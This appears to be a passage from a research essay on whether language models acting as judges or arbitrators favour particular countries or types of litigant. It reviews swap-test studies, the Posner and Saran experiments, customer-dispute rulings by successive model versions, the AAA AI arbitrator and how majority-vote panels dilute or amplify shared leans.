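Those models were all finished products, so their ratings cannot show which stage of development produced the home favour. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions the same developers had post-trained for conversation. They tested seven pairs of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters), each pair from a different developer.

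The task was closer to judging than a survey is. Each scenario described an incident between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft after it had crossed the border. One question asked which country had acted more justifiably, and another asked which had acted less justifiably. The researchers used 28 pairs of countries, reversed the order of the names, and wrote versions in which either the first or the second country was the aggressor. They kept 31 of the 79 scenarios, those in which the answers to the two questions usually showed the same preference.

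They measured the lean towards China in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing China over its opponent. Zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and +3 means odds of about 20 to 1. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral, between −0.73 and −0.15. The seventh, GLM's, scored −1.47, but it may not be a true base model.

Post-training moved six of the seven models towards their developer's side. The three Western models moved away from China by between 0.72 and 2.04. Of the four Chinese models, Qwen moved towards China by 3.06, GLM by 1.36 and Baichuan by 0.42, while Yi moved away by 0.25. The direction of the shifts alone is weak evidence, since chance would produce a split at least this lopsided 12.5 per cent of the time. A test that also counts the size of each shift gives a probability of 3.2 per cent.

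The table below shows the post-trained models' results, first when they had to answer immediately and then when they wrote one or two sentences of reasons before answering.

| Model | Developer's country | Lean towards China, immediate answer | Lean towards China, after giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | France | −2.77 | −3.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | −1.01 | −4.65 |
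| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | −0.10 | −2.47 |

Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen clearly favoured China overall. It preferred China to the United States by 4.34 and to Japan by 4.39, but to Indonesia by only 0.78, so it was partly leaning against Western countries and their allies. Baichuan favoured China only against Venezuela and Indonesia, and Yi clearly favoured it only against the United States. GLM leaned mildly against China in general.

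Log-odds can exaggerate the effect on verdicts, because each verdict counts as one vote however high its probability. When the models gave reasons, Qwen chose China in only about half of its 60 verdicts, because its choices for China were largely offset by choices against it when the countries swapped places. Mistral chose China in about a quarter of its verdicts and Gemma in slightly more.

Knowledge of real events doesn't fully explain these leans. Bladon and Bent repeated the test with invented countries, some of whose names suggested a culture. Qwen most favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and least favoured Bretherland, which sounds English. Mistral most favoured Bretherland. Instructing Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, regardless of the countries, only reduced its lean by 56 per cent on one question and 36 per cent on the other.

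The study's title overstates the evidence. A base model may have a preference that a multiple-choice question fails to bring out, and post-training might only have made it visible. Bladon and Bent acknowledge this, and they could not tell which part of post-training was responsible or whether any developer intended the result. They also left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese developers are likely to have firm rules, so Chinese models might look more alike on those.

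### Evidence of a shared lean

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, found that ten American and ten Chinese models all answered questions about values more like Americans than like Chinese people. They gave the models a questionnaire on moral intuitions and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce are justifiable, and compared the answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. If developers had given their models national values, the Chinese models should have answered more like the Chinese people.

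The researchers measured resemblance by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two sets of answers have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to American respondents was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents. That gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones, and on the moral questionnaire the model's origin made no detectable difference. The moral questionnaire is less convincing, because even the average Chinese person's answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of other Chinese people. The models' answers were also closer to the Americans', but by a much larger margin.

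Haslett and colleagues suggest three causes: the large share of English in the training text, the training of new models on the outputs of American ones, and a common post-training method that rewards harmlessness. They had no access to the developers' data and could not test these explanations.

A model can share a country's values without favouring that country. One that shares American views on divorce or corporal punishment may still treat the United States and China alike in a dispute over fishing rights. But those views could affect its judgment in a case about family law or human rights, whoever the parties were.

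An experiment on policy endorsements comes closer to measuring partiality. Chupilkin (2026, *Geopolitical alignment*) described two technical policies, a shared customs platform and a system for reporting cyber attacks, and varied one sentence naming the policy's supporter. Four models scored each version out of 100, ten times, first with a number alone and then with a short justification as well. The table gives the average score in each condition, with the justified score second.

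| Model | United States supports it | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5, 82.2 | 78.6, 82.5 | 66.6, 70.2 | 63.2, 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0, 72.0 | 72.0, 72.0 | 54.5, 53.9 | 56.9, 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0, 85.0 | 83.0, 81.2 | 49.9, 69.2 | 36.2, 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2, 74.8 | 83.5, 74.5 | 84.8, 61.5 | 81.0, 47.8 |

When asked only for a number, the three American models gave lower ratings when China was the supporter, while DeepSeek treated all four supporters about equally. That looks like a difference between American and Chinese models, though DeepSeek did not favour China. The difference disappeared when the models had to justify their ratings. DeepSeek's average rating fell by 23.3 points for China and 33.3 for Russia, compared with about 10 for the United States and 9 for the European Union.

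Asking for reasons also made the models more alike. The gap between American and Chinese support ranged from 0.4 points for DeepSeek to 35 for Gemini when no reasons were requested, but all four gaps lay between 12 and 18 points when they were. Courts and arbitrators normally have to give reasons, so the rise Chupilkin found in DeepSeek's gap would worry anyone who relied on a Chinese model to balance American ones.

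DeepSeek was told to give its score before its justification, so it may have lowered the score because it had to justify it, rather than because it reasoned for longer. Bladon and Bent had the models give their reasons first, and three of their four Chinese models still moved against China.

Chupilkin found that the models treated Western support as a sign of credibility and Chinese or Russian support as a warning about surveillance or data security. Some of those concerns are relevant to whether a shared cyber-security system would work, so a model that rates the policy lower for those reasons is not clearly partial. It would be partial if it did the same to a legal claim whose merits did not depend on trust. The experiment covered only two policies.

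*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest range of models, but it measures willingness to help rather than judgement. It tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests from users who wanted to gain power, weaken someone else, or take someone else's power for themselves. It varied the nationalities of the user and the target, then swapped them. One set of comparisons paired the United States with China, or an American ally with a Chinese one.

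When the user wanted only to weaken the target, the odds of a refusal were 17 per cent lower if the target was on the American side. When the user also stood to gain the power, the odds were 12 per cent lower, which was not statistically significant. These effects are small in practice, since refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between the two sides. The direction was the same for American and Chinese models, and there was no sign that the developer's country mattered, though a small difference could have gone undetected with only 12 models from each country.

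In PowerBench, models were readier to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take it from others. They favoured American users only when nobody would lose. Chupilkin found the opposite lean, in favour of policies with American support. Models from different countries can therefore share a lean on each task, but the country they favour can change from task to task.

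### When models learn who the author is

*Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether models ignore who wrote a text when they rate it. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral assessed 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and public health topics. The study sometimes gave no author and sometimes attributed the statement to another language model or to a person of a stated nationality. The models made 192,000 assessments in total, which works out at ten of each statement by each model.

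When no author was named, the four models agreed closely, and each gave consistent judgements. The University of Zurich's *New Publication* says this challenges the idea of an "AI war of ideologies", in which each country's models promote its own views. But agreement does not show that the models were impartial, any more than it does for a unanimous bench of judges.

The agreement broke down once the models were told who had written a statement. All four agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to a Chinese person, and DeepSeek's agreement fell especially sharply. This is a kind of swap test, because the words stayed the same, and the result is the opposite of home favour. It is consistent with a shared bias against Chinese authors that is stronger in DeepSeek. DeepSeek may instead have marked down statements it did not expect a Chinese person to make, which would be a mistake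 about the task rather than hostility to the author.

The experiment described in the University of Zurich's *LLM judgement* shows that an irrelevant label can change how a model rates a statement. Spitale's conclusion there, that language models are "useful assistants, but never judges", is broader than the experiment supports. A legal case gives a model more information than a single statement does, and the parties' identities are sometimes relevant.

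### Swapping countries in legal scenarios

The experiment closest to an international court is a swap test on war crimes, genocide, aggression and similar violations. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios with help from researchers in international law. In one, a state's forces drop a large bomb on an apartment building to kill a single suspect. A second version swaps the attacking and attacked countries and changes nothing else. Seven models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, or argue for one side.

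The models were Gemma 4 and two sizes of GPT-OSS from the United States, Mistral Small from France, and MiniMax and two sizes of Qwen 3.5 from China. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared each pair of answers and scored the difference in treatment from 0 to 15. The score covered wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and the assignment of blame.

Two answers from one model always differ somewhat. Rewording only the first line of the prompt produced an average unevenness score of 2.5, and exchanging the countries in the same scenarios produced 3.8. A better measure is therefore how much higher each model's score was for countries in conflict or tension than for peaceful or invented ones. The difference was 0.5 to 0.9 points for the four Western models, and 1.3, 1.7 and 2.1 for the three Chinese ones. The two Qwen models scored 1.6 and 2.4 points higher on scenarios involving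 China than on their other conflict scenarios. No other model scored more than 0.55 points higher on the China scenarios.

A model can treat two countries unevenly without preferring either one. The smaller Qwen model rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22 per cent of conflict pairs, and the larger one did so in 14 per cent. A model might analyse an attack by one state but, when the roles were reversed, reply that no such attack had happened. Telling both models to accept the stated facts made them more even-handed. A state that brought a true but surprising claim before such a judge would still be at a disadvantage.

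Abboud and colleagues also counted how often the seven models, taken together, treated one country better than the other. The models treated Israel better than Iran in 171 comparisons and worse in 22. They favoured the United States over China by 154 to 48, Ukraine over Russia by 176 to 28, and South Korea over North Korea by 192 to 23. These totals look like a shared lean towards the West and its allies, but they don't show whether the Chinese models leaned the same way as the others.

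Claude, the judge, might itself have been biased, so the researchers checked it in several ways. Claude graded no models from its own family. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, graded the same answers more harshly but ranked the seven models in almost the same order. Two human annotators scored 50 pairs. Claude agreed with them reasonably well on the half chosen at random, but poorly on the half chosen because Claude and GLM-4.7 had disagreed. Both judges also graded a sample with the countries' names and other identifying details removed.

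Hiding the names barely changed how uneven Claude rated the answers. Its scores fell by 0.25 points for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.05 for invented ones. When Claude named a favoured country both with and without the names, it named the same one in 92 per cent of cases. For 11 of 24 countries, however, hiding the names moved the share of comparisons in their favour closer to half. In the comparisons between China and the United States where Claude named a favoured country, China's share rose from 21 per cent with the names visible to 46 per cent with them hidden, though each percentage comes from only about 30 comparisons. Abboud and colleagues could not tell whether hiding the names had removed Claude's prejudice or background knowledge it needed to read the answers correctly. The apparent lean of 154 to 48 towards the United States may therefore come partly from Claude rather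 than from the answers. Anyone who uses one model to test another for partiality should check the direction of its findings as well as their size.

### The language of the prompt

A panel's operator chooses the language of the case file as well as the models. In the study by Chang and colleagues, DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favourably in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o showed a broadly similar pattern, so the effect is not limited to Chinese models. It may come from differences in the news and commentary available in each language.

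Bladon and Bent found that Mistral, a French model, leaned against France by 1.46 when the scenario was in English and towards France by 0.45 when it was in French. The size of this shift is uncertain, because in English Mistral gave little probability to either of the permitted answers. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven post-trained models towards China, but that could easily be chance, and the base models moved by a similar amount on average. Qwen, a Chinese model, moved the other way, as its lean towards China fell from 2.91 in English to 1.92 in Chinese.

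For Mistral, nearly all of the change came from the language of the scenario. Its lean against China almost vanished when the scenario was in Chinese and the question in English, but it remained substantial when only the question was in Chinese. Translating the instructions to a judge while leaving the parties' documents in their original language might therefore do little to make it treat the parties more evenly. The translations came from another language model, Claude, whose choice of words could account for some of the effect.

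In the surveys by Haslett and colleagues, prompting the models in Chinese or asking them to answer as a person from China brought their answers slightly closer to those of Chinese people, but the answers were still more like those of Americans.

PowerBench tested models in eight languages and found that language had large effects on refusal rates, but these effects differed from model to model. One model might refuse more requests in Hindi and another more in French, and any two models' rankings of the languages by refusal rate were almost unrelated. Averaged over all the models, refusal rates in the eight languages were within 5 percentage points of one another. If language affects judging as it affects refusals, a panel of different models could even out some effects that a panel of copies of one model would repeat.

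### How well nationality predicts a model's lean

A developer's nationality predicts how a model's leanings compare with those of other models better than it predicts which country the model favours. Bladon and Bent's four Chinese models averaged 2.1 points more favourable to China than the three Western ones when they answered at once, and 2.2 points more after they gave reasons. But the Chinese models' average fell from +0.6 to −0.6, so after giving reasons they leaned against China on average, though less than the Western models did. DeepSeek shows the same pattern, with higher ratings of Xi but a preference for Macron.

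Even the comparison between Chinese and Western models doesn't reliably predict how any particular model will answer. The immediate answers of the four Chinese models span 3.6 on the log-odds scale, while the average difference between Chinese and Western models is 2.1, or 1.4 without Qwen. A judge's nationality is much more informative in The Hague, where it predicts votes for the judge's own state and, less reliably, alignment with other states.

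Europe's models are the hardest to predict because Mistral is the only European developer in these experiments. It showed little sign of favouring France in English, but in Bladon and Bent's test its immediate answers leaned against China more strongly than those of either American model. It therefore can't be assumed to be a neutral judge between the United States and China.

The evidence for home favour also comes from models that are older or smaller than the best now available. PowerBench tested newer models and found no effect of the developer's country, but it used a different task, so it cannot show whether home favour is fading.

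An operator would do better to run a swap test on each candidate model than to balance an American model with a Chinese one. The test would use the language of the case and the same requirement to give reasons. Qwen and GLM would both count as Chinese members of a panel, but after giving reasons in Bladon and Bent's test, Qwen's odds were about 2 to 1 in China's favour and GLM's were about 12 to 1 against. Hiding the parties' names may help where their identity has no legal importance, but the choice of model still matters when the names must stay.

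## How models decide disputes: rules, sympathy and the type of litigant

Most disputes that people might hand to a model involve no foreign state or rival model. When a customer complains about a company, or a builder claims payment from a client, the model has no stake in who wins. It still has to decide what the case file leaves open, such as how much proof to require or what an unclear clause means. If it usually decides such points the same way, it repeatedly benefits one type of litigant. For example, a model that requires strict proof helps respondents, because the applicant normally has to prove the claim. That tendency is a disposition, like the activism and restraint that divide judges in Strasbourg.

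Models can differ widely in this respect. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models gave 158,388 recommendations on whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal came along and money could fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. A model that advises a party to break a contract may still, as a judge, order that party to pay for it. But where a judge can order either payment or performance, GPT-5's view of contracts would seem to suit the party that wants to get out of the contract.

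### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2026, first circulated in January 2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The case closely follows a real one from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court has convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes because he helped to supply a force that attacked civilians. The question on appeal is whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed this help towards the crimes.

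Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant and the precedent. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The file also contained one of two real appeal decisions, neither of them strictly binding. The conviction was consistent with the decision that held specific direction unnecessary, but departed from the one that held it necessary.

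GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the published differences and regression results.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
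| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 93 per cent of the time and the sympathetic defendant's 56 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's rates were 84 and 90 per cent respectively, a difference that is not statistically significant. Precedent did affect GPT-4o, which upheld 98 per cent of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76 per cent when it did not. Oddly, the judges upheld more convictions when the precedent was against conviction.

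The evidence about the judges is weak. Only about eight judges decided each version, and nearly all the effect of sympathy comes from the 40 per cent in the first row. The defendants also differed in nationality, so judges prejudiced against Serbs would produce the same gap as judges moved by remorse. The evidence about GPT-4o is stronger but narrower, because 100 runs of one model show how stable that model is, not how 100 independent judges would vote.

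GPT-4o also seems to have leaned towards upholding convictions, even when the precedent called for reversal. In those cases it upheld about 75 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the students. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards whatever the lower court decided, since appeal courts usually affirm. When they changed the prompt to ask for a legal scholar's assessment of the ruling instead of a judge's decision on the appeal, GPT-4o's answers went against the trial court much more often in those cases.

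Telling GPT-4o to judge more like a human had less effect. Posner and Saran told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too. GPT-4o then mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work in its opinions but dismissed it, and the two defendants still fared about equally. They also asked it to decide Horvat's case, with the precedent for conviction, as a *legal realist*. Realists hold that judges look beyond the rules to fairness and consequences, whereas *formalists* hold that judges should apply only the rules. GPT-4o still upheld the conviction every time and used policy arguments to defend the rule. Only the scholar prompt produced a sympathy effect. Posner and Saran count this as a resemblance to the judges, but by their own description GPT-4o was harsher on the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the judges did.

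The researchers repeated the original test on six newer models, each at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both settings, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant at one setting. Gemini 3 Pro showed no sympathy effect. Its verdicts differed from those of the judges and the students about as much as if it had always followed the precedent.

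Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues about sympathy because it received only summaries of the longest documents, while some newer models received the full text. This is a poor explanation, because the cues were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

### A cap on damages

A war crimes appeal is an unusual case, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) turned to a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had presented to 61 federal judges. A court has valued the injured passenger's pain, scarring and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her all of it, while Kansas law would cap the award at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

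In half the versions, the judge sits in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, the judge sits in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties lived, which was never the state where the accident happened. They also varied whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic.

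| Decision-maker | Chose the expected law | Pattern in the departures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | No departures |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | More under the standard than the rule |
| GPT-4o | 90% | More under the standard; avoided the cap |
| o4-mini | 79% | Varied with the place of the accident |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | More under the standard; avoided the cap |
| US federal judges | 52% | More under the standard; avoided the cap |
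| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | Avoided the cap |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Always chose the state where both parties lived |

Sympathy did not sway any of the models, and its effect on the judges was not statistically significant. There is a hint of an effect in the Wyoming cases, where every judge followed the rule when it helped the more sympathetic party. When the rule hurt that party, 75 per cent followed it in one version and 33 per cent in the other. But these groups were small, and the South Dakota cases show no similar pattern.

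The judges' dislike of the cap is clearer. They applied it in 31 per cent of cases, although the law they were expected to apply required it in 46 per cent. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard, which gives the judge more discretion. A judge who avoids the cap for any badly injured person is disposed to favour injured claimants, whoever they are. GPT-4o and both Llama models showed the same disposition, perhaps because their training text contains many complaints about such caps.

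A judge who departed from the expected law was not always mistaken. Posner and Saran argue that South Dakota's standard lets a judge weigh several connections with each state. One judge chose Kansas law partly because the parties had rented the car in Kansas and the passenger was treated there. If that was lawful, the judges' true error rate was lower than 48 per cent. GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota would then show that it consistently preferred one permissible reading, as well as that it made no mistakes. It applies that reading to every litigant, while the reading a judge applies would vary from one judge to another.

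### Impartiality or a legal philosophy

Whether a judge who spares Horvat and convicts Vuković is partial depends on what counts as part of the merits. If the law makes a defendant's remorse irrelevant to guilt, that judge is partial, and a model that treats the two defendants alike is impartial. But Posner and Saran concede that a judge might take remorse as a sign that the defendant had not intended the crimes, in which case it would be relevant evidence. A realist could go further and argue that the law relies on judges to soften rules that would otherwise produce unjust results, so a judge who ignores a party's circumstances is neglecting part of the job.

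Posner argues for preferring the human judges because the models decided much as law students did, and few people would want law students on the bench. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he added that models learn the "official story" of law from judges' written reasons, which may not be the real ones. The comparison with students has two weaknesses. Students may be unfit to judge because they lack experience of evidence and of people, even if they are right to ignore sympathy. The students in the war crimes experiment also discussed policy in 63 per cent of their explanations, while GPT-4o never did, so the model resembled them more in its verdicts than in its reasoning.

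Written reasons would not have revealed the partiality, because no judge in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy. Three judges voted to reverse a conviction after giving reasons that supported it, a mistake GPT-4o never made. Researchers could detect the effect of sympathy only because the experiment worked as a swap test.

Formalism can protect a litigant from a judge's likes and dislikes, but it doesn't treat all types of litigant equally well, because a judge who always follows the rules gives an advantage to whoever wrote them. In the accident case, a state legislature wrote the rules, and it at least has to answer to voters. But companies often write the rules that govern disputes with their own customers.

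### Ninety-nine customer disputes

Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some of its customers' complaints to Kleros, a platform on which randomly selected members of the public act as jurors. The complaints are about problems such as failed transfers and withdrawals that the customer denies making. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models 99 of these disputes and the same decision rules as the human jurors.

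| Model | Rulings for the customer | Rulings for Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, disagreed on 11 cases. In ten of them, Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer and Opus 4.8 ruled for the company. If the two versions were equally inclined to favour customers and differed only by chance, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 1.2 per cent of the time. The number of rulings Opus 4.8 made for customers is closer to that of a competitor's model than to that of Opus 4.7, although the competitor's model may have favoured different customers.

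The explanations in the changed cases suggest a stricter view of the *burden of proof*, the rule that decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. One customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer because it saw a strong initial case of fraud that Lemon had failed to answer. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove the company was at fault. It noted that the payment had gone to a legitimate processor and thought a data breach elsewhere was the more likely explanation.

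A lawyer would recognise both approaches, and the stricter one also moved a case in the customer's favour. But its effect depends on who has the evidence. A company keeps the login records and authentication logs, while the customer may have little more than a denial. Opus 4.8 also read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour, whereas many legal systems read an unclear term in a consumer contract against the business that drafted it.

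The test cannot show whether Opus 4.8 favours companies or favours respondents in general, because the company is the respondent in these disputes. The same problem arises at the European Court of Human Rights, where the government is nearly always the respondent. An experimenter could tell these apart by giving the model cases in which a company sues a customer on equally weak evidence. If the model is only strict about proof, it should then rule for the customer.

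The figures also don't show which model was right. According to Wolters Kluwer, Opus 4.7's rulings were closer to the human jurors', but the jurors may have been too generous. The article also comes from people at Kleros, a company that runs juries. Federico Ast founded it and is its chief executive, William George is its director of research, and Robert Dean sits on its supervisory board. They are therefore not neutral about the article's recommendation to use panels of several models instead of one. This is a reason to treat the recommendation with care, though they have made the data available for others to check.

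At these rates, a service that handled 10,000 similar complaints a year would rule for about 900 fewer customers after the model update, even though neither the law nor the contracts had changed. Those customers might never learn that the update was the reason unless the service had to disclose which version it used.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit arbitration provider, uses AI under closer supervision. Its AI arbitrator drafts awards, and a human arbitrator reviews and issues them. The service opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that needed no hearing, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association trained the system on its own construction awards, more than 1,500 of them according to Travers Smith's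 *AI arbitrators*, and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the service now covers commercial as well as construction cases. It is still limited to two-party cases decided on documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, and check the AI's summaries for mistakes. The AI analyses the main issues, and a human arbitrator can correct the analysis. It then drafts an award for the arbitrator to revise and issue. The parties never see the analysis or the draft.

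Few real outcomes can be available to study. The system had not issued its first award as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). On its *AI Arbitrator* page, the American Arbitration Association advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent and decisions 20 to 25 per cent faster, but gives no results on partiality. Notes to a video on oversight, in the same material, mention evaluations to identify potential bias but not their results. Parties would benefit from knowing how often the drafts favour contractors over the clients who hire them, and whether swapping the parties' names changes the result.

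Such tests are more important when a model is trained on past awards, because it can learn from their outcomes as well as their stated reasons. Posner and Saran thought a model trained on judges' opinions would be unlikely to learn about sympathy, which the opinions never mention, but might pick up a statistical link between the type of case and the result. Similarly, if the arbitrators who made those 1,500 awards tended to give contractors the benefit of the doubt, the system could do the same while citing only the contract.

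The human arbitrator could correct such a lean, but reads the AI's analysis before deciding and may be influenced by it. Knowing how often arbitrators reverse the draft's outcome would help only a little, because a low rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that arbitrators defer to them. A better check would be to have some arbitrators decide before they see the AI's analysis.

How much an arbitrator may rely on AI is also becoming a legal question. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that California has moved closer to becoming the first state to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. A Canadian decision has already set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance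 when the award contains no obvious errors. If the AI service kept its drafts, a court could at least compare them with the award the arbitrator signed.

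## When a majority vote removes partiality and when it strengthens it

The argument for a panel of several models, which the Kleros article recommends, is also the argument for a bench of judges from many countries:

1. The members of the panel do not all lean towards the same party.
2. Their leans are opposed, or at least independent of one another.
3. Voting cancels leans that are opposed or independent.

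Therefore the panel is impartial, even if some or all of its members are not.

The examples below test these premises on an invented dispute between A and B. The case is so close that an impartial judge would vote for each side half the time, so any difference between A's chance of winning and 50 per cent is partiality. The panel members do not try to persuade one another before voting, and they vote independently unless stated otherwise.

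### One partial member

Suppose one member votes for A with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.5. The members' leans differ and are independent, so this example tests whether voting then cancels them. It doesn't. On a panel of three, the partial member decides the case only when the other two split, which happens half the time. A lean of 40 percentage points therefore shrinks to 20, and A wins 70 per cent of the time. On a panel of seventeen, the other sixteen members split evenly about 20 per cent of the time, and A wins about 58 per cent of the time. In general,

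panel's lean = partial member's lean × probability that the other members tie

This is *dilution*, and in a close case it works slowly. A's chance would be 62.5 per cent on a Strasbourg Chamber of seven and would not fall to 51 per cent until the panel had about a thousand members. Dilution is much stronger in clearer cases. If each of the other sixteen members on a panel of seventeen voted for A with probability 0.2, they would tie only about once in 180 cases, so the partial member's vote would hardly ever decide the outcome. That is consistent with Voeten's finding that national judges in Strasbourg were seldom in a position to decide a case.

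### Two opposed members

Now suppose that three members vote for A with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The first two lean equally strongly in opposite directions, and voting does cancel their leans. They split 82 per cent of the time, leaving the decision to the third member, who is equally likely to vote either way. The rest of the time they agree, on A as often as on B, so A wins exactly half the time overall.

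Posner and de Figueiredo thought that their evidence of judges voting for their own states had "limited significance" because the two parties' judges were about equally loyal, so their votes would usually cancel out.

But when two members cancel each other out, the others gain influence. If the third member in the example votes for A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, A wins 58.2 per cent of the time. If the other two members were impartial, A would win only 55 per cent of the time, because impartial colleagues agree with each other more often than opposed partisans do. On a bench of fifteen with two opposed national judges and thirteen others who each vote for A with probability 0.6, A wins about 77 per cent of the time. Posner and de Figueiredo were therefore right to treat bloc partiality among the other judges as the more important question.

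Opposed leans also cancel only if they are equally strong. If B's supporter votes for A with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the third member is impartial, A wins 60 per cent of the time. Leans that cancel in one dispute may not in the next. An American and a Chinese model might lean in opposite directions when the United States faces China, but in the same direction when Israel faces Iran.

### A lean that every member shares

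The most important premise is that members lean towards different parties. Suppose instead that every member votes for A with probability 0.6. The table compares this panel with the panel that has one strongly partial member.

| Panel size | A's chance with one member at 0.9 and the rest at 0.5 | A's chance with every member at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | 70% | 64.8% |
| 17 | 58% | 80% |
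| 101 | 53% | 98% |

Adding members to a panel that decides by majority vote reduces the effect of one judge's partiality but increases the effect of a lean that all the members share. On a panel of seventeen, a mild lean toward A in every member harms B more than a single member who almost always votes for A.

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, use a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time to explain how a majority vote can strengthen a bias. A single toss often comes up tails, but most of a thousand tosses will almost certainly be heads. They see the same effect in American presidential elections, where each state's electors normally go to the candidate who led in that state. Clinton's six-point lead over Bush among voters became a 37-point lead among electors.

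They also consider a rule under which each faction's chance of winning equals its share of the members, as when a panel picks one member by lot and adopts that member's view. A would then win 60 per cent of the time, whatever the panel's size. If the members share a lean towards A, B is better off with this lottery than with a majority vote, at least in a close case.

### Condorcet's theorem with the lean in place of competence

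The last column of the table uses the same arithmetic as an argument in favour of panels, the jury theorem, which goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. It concerns voters who choose between a right and a wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the modern version with two premises: the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each is right with the same probability *p*, above one half. If both premises hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

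By the law of large numbers, the share of voters who are right gets closer to *p* as the group grows. Since *p* is above one half, the probability that a majority is right approaches 1.

The proof that the majority of a large panel of competent judges will almost certainly choose the right answer also works if we replace "votes for the right answer" with "votes for A". If the judges each lean slightly towards A, the majority of a large enough panel will almost certainly choose A, so voting strengthens the partiality they share.

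Real judges can be both competent and partial. Suppose A deserves to win half of all cases and B the other half. Each judge votes for A 80 per cent of the time when A deserves to win, and 60 per cent of the time when B does. The judge is therefore right in 80 per cent of the cases A deserves to win and 40 per cent of those B deserves to win, or 60 per cent overall. A panel of seventeen such judges is right in 99.7 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. Adding sixteen judges leaves overall accuracy at about 60 per cent, but nearly all of the mistakes now go against B.

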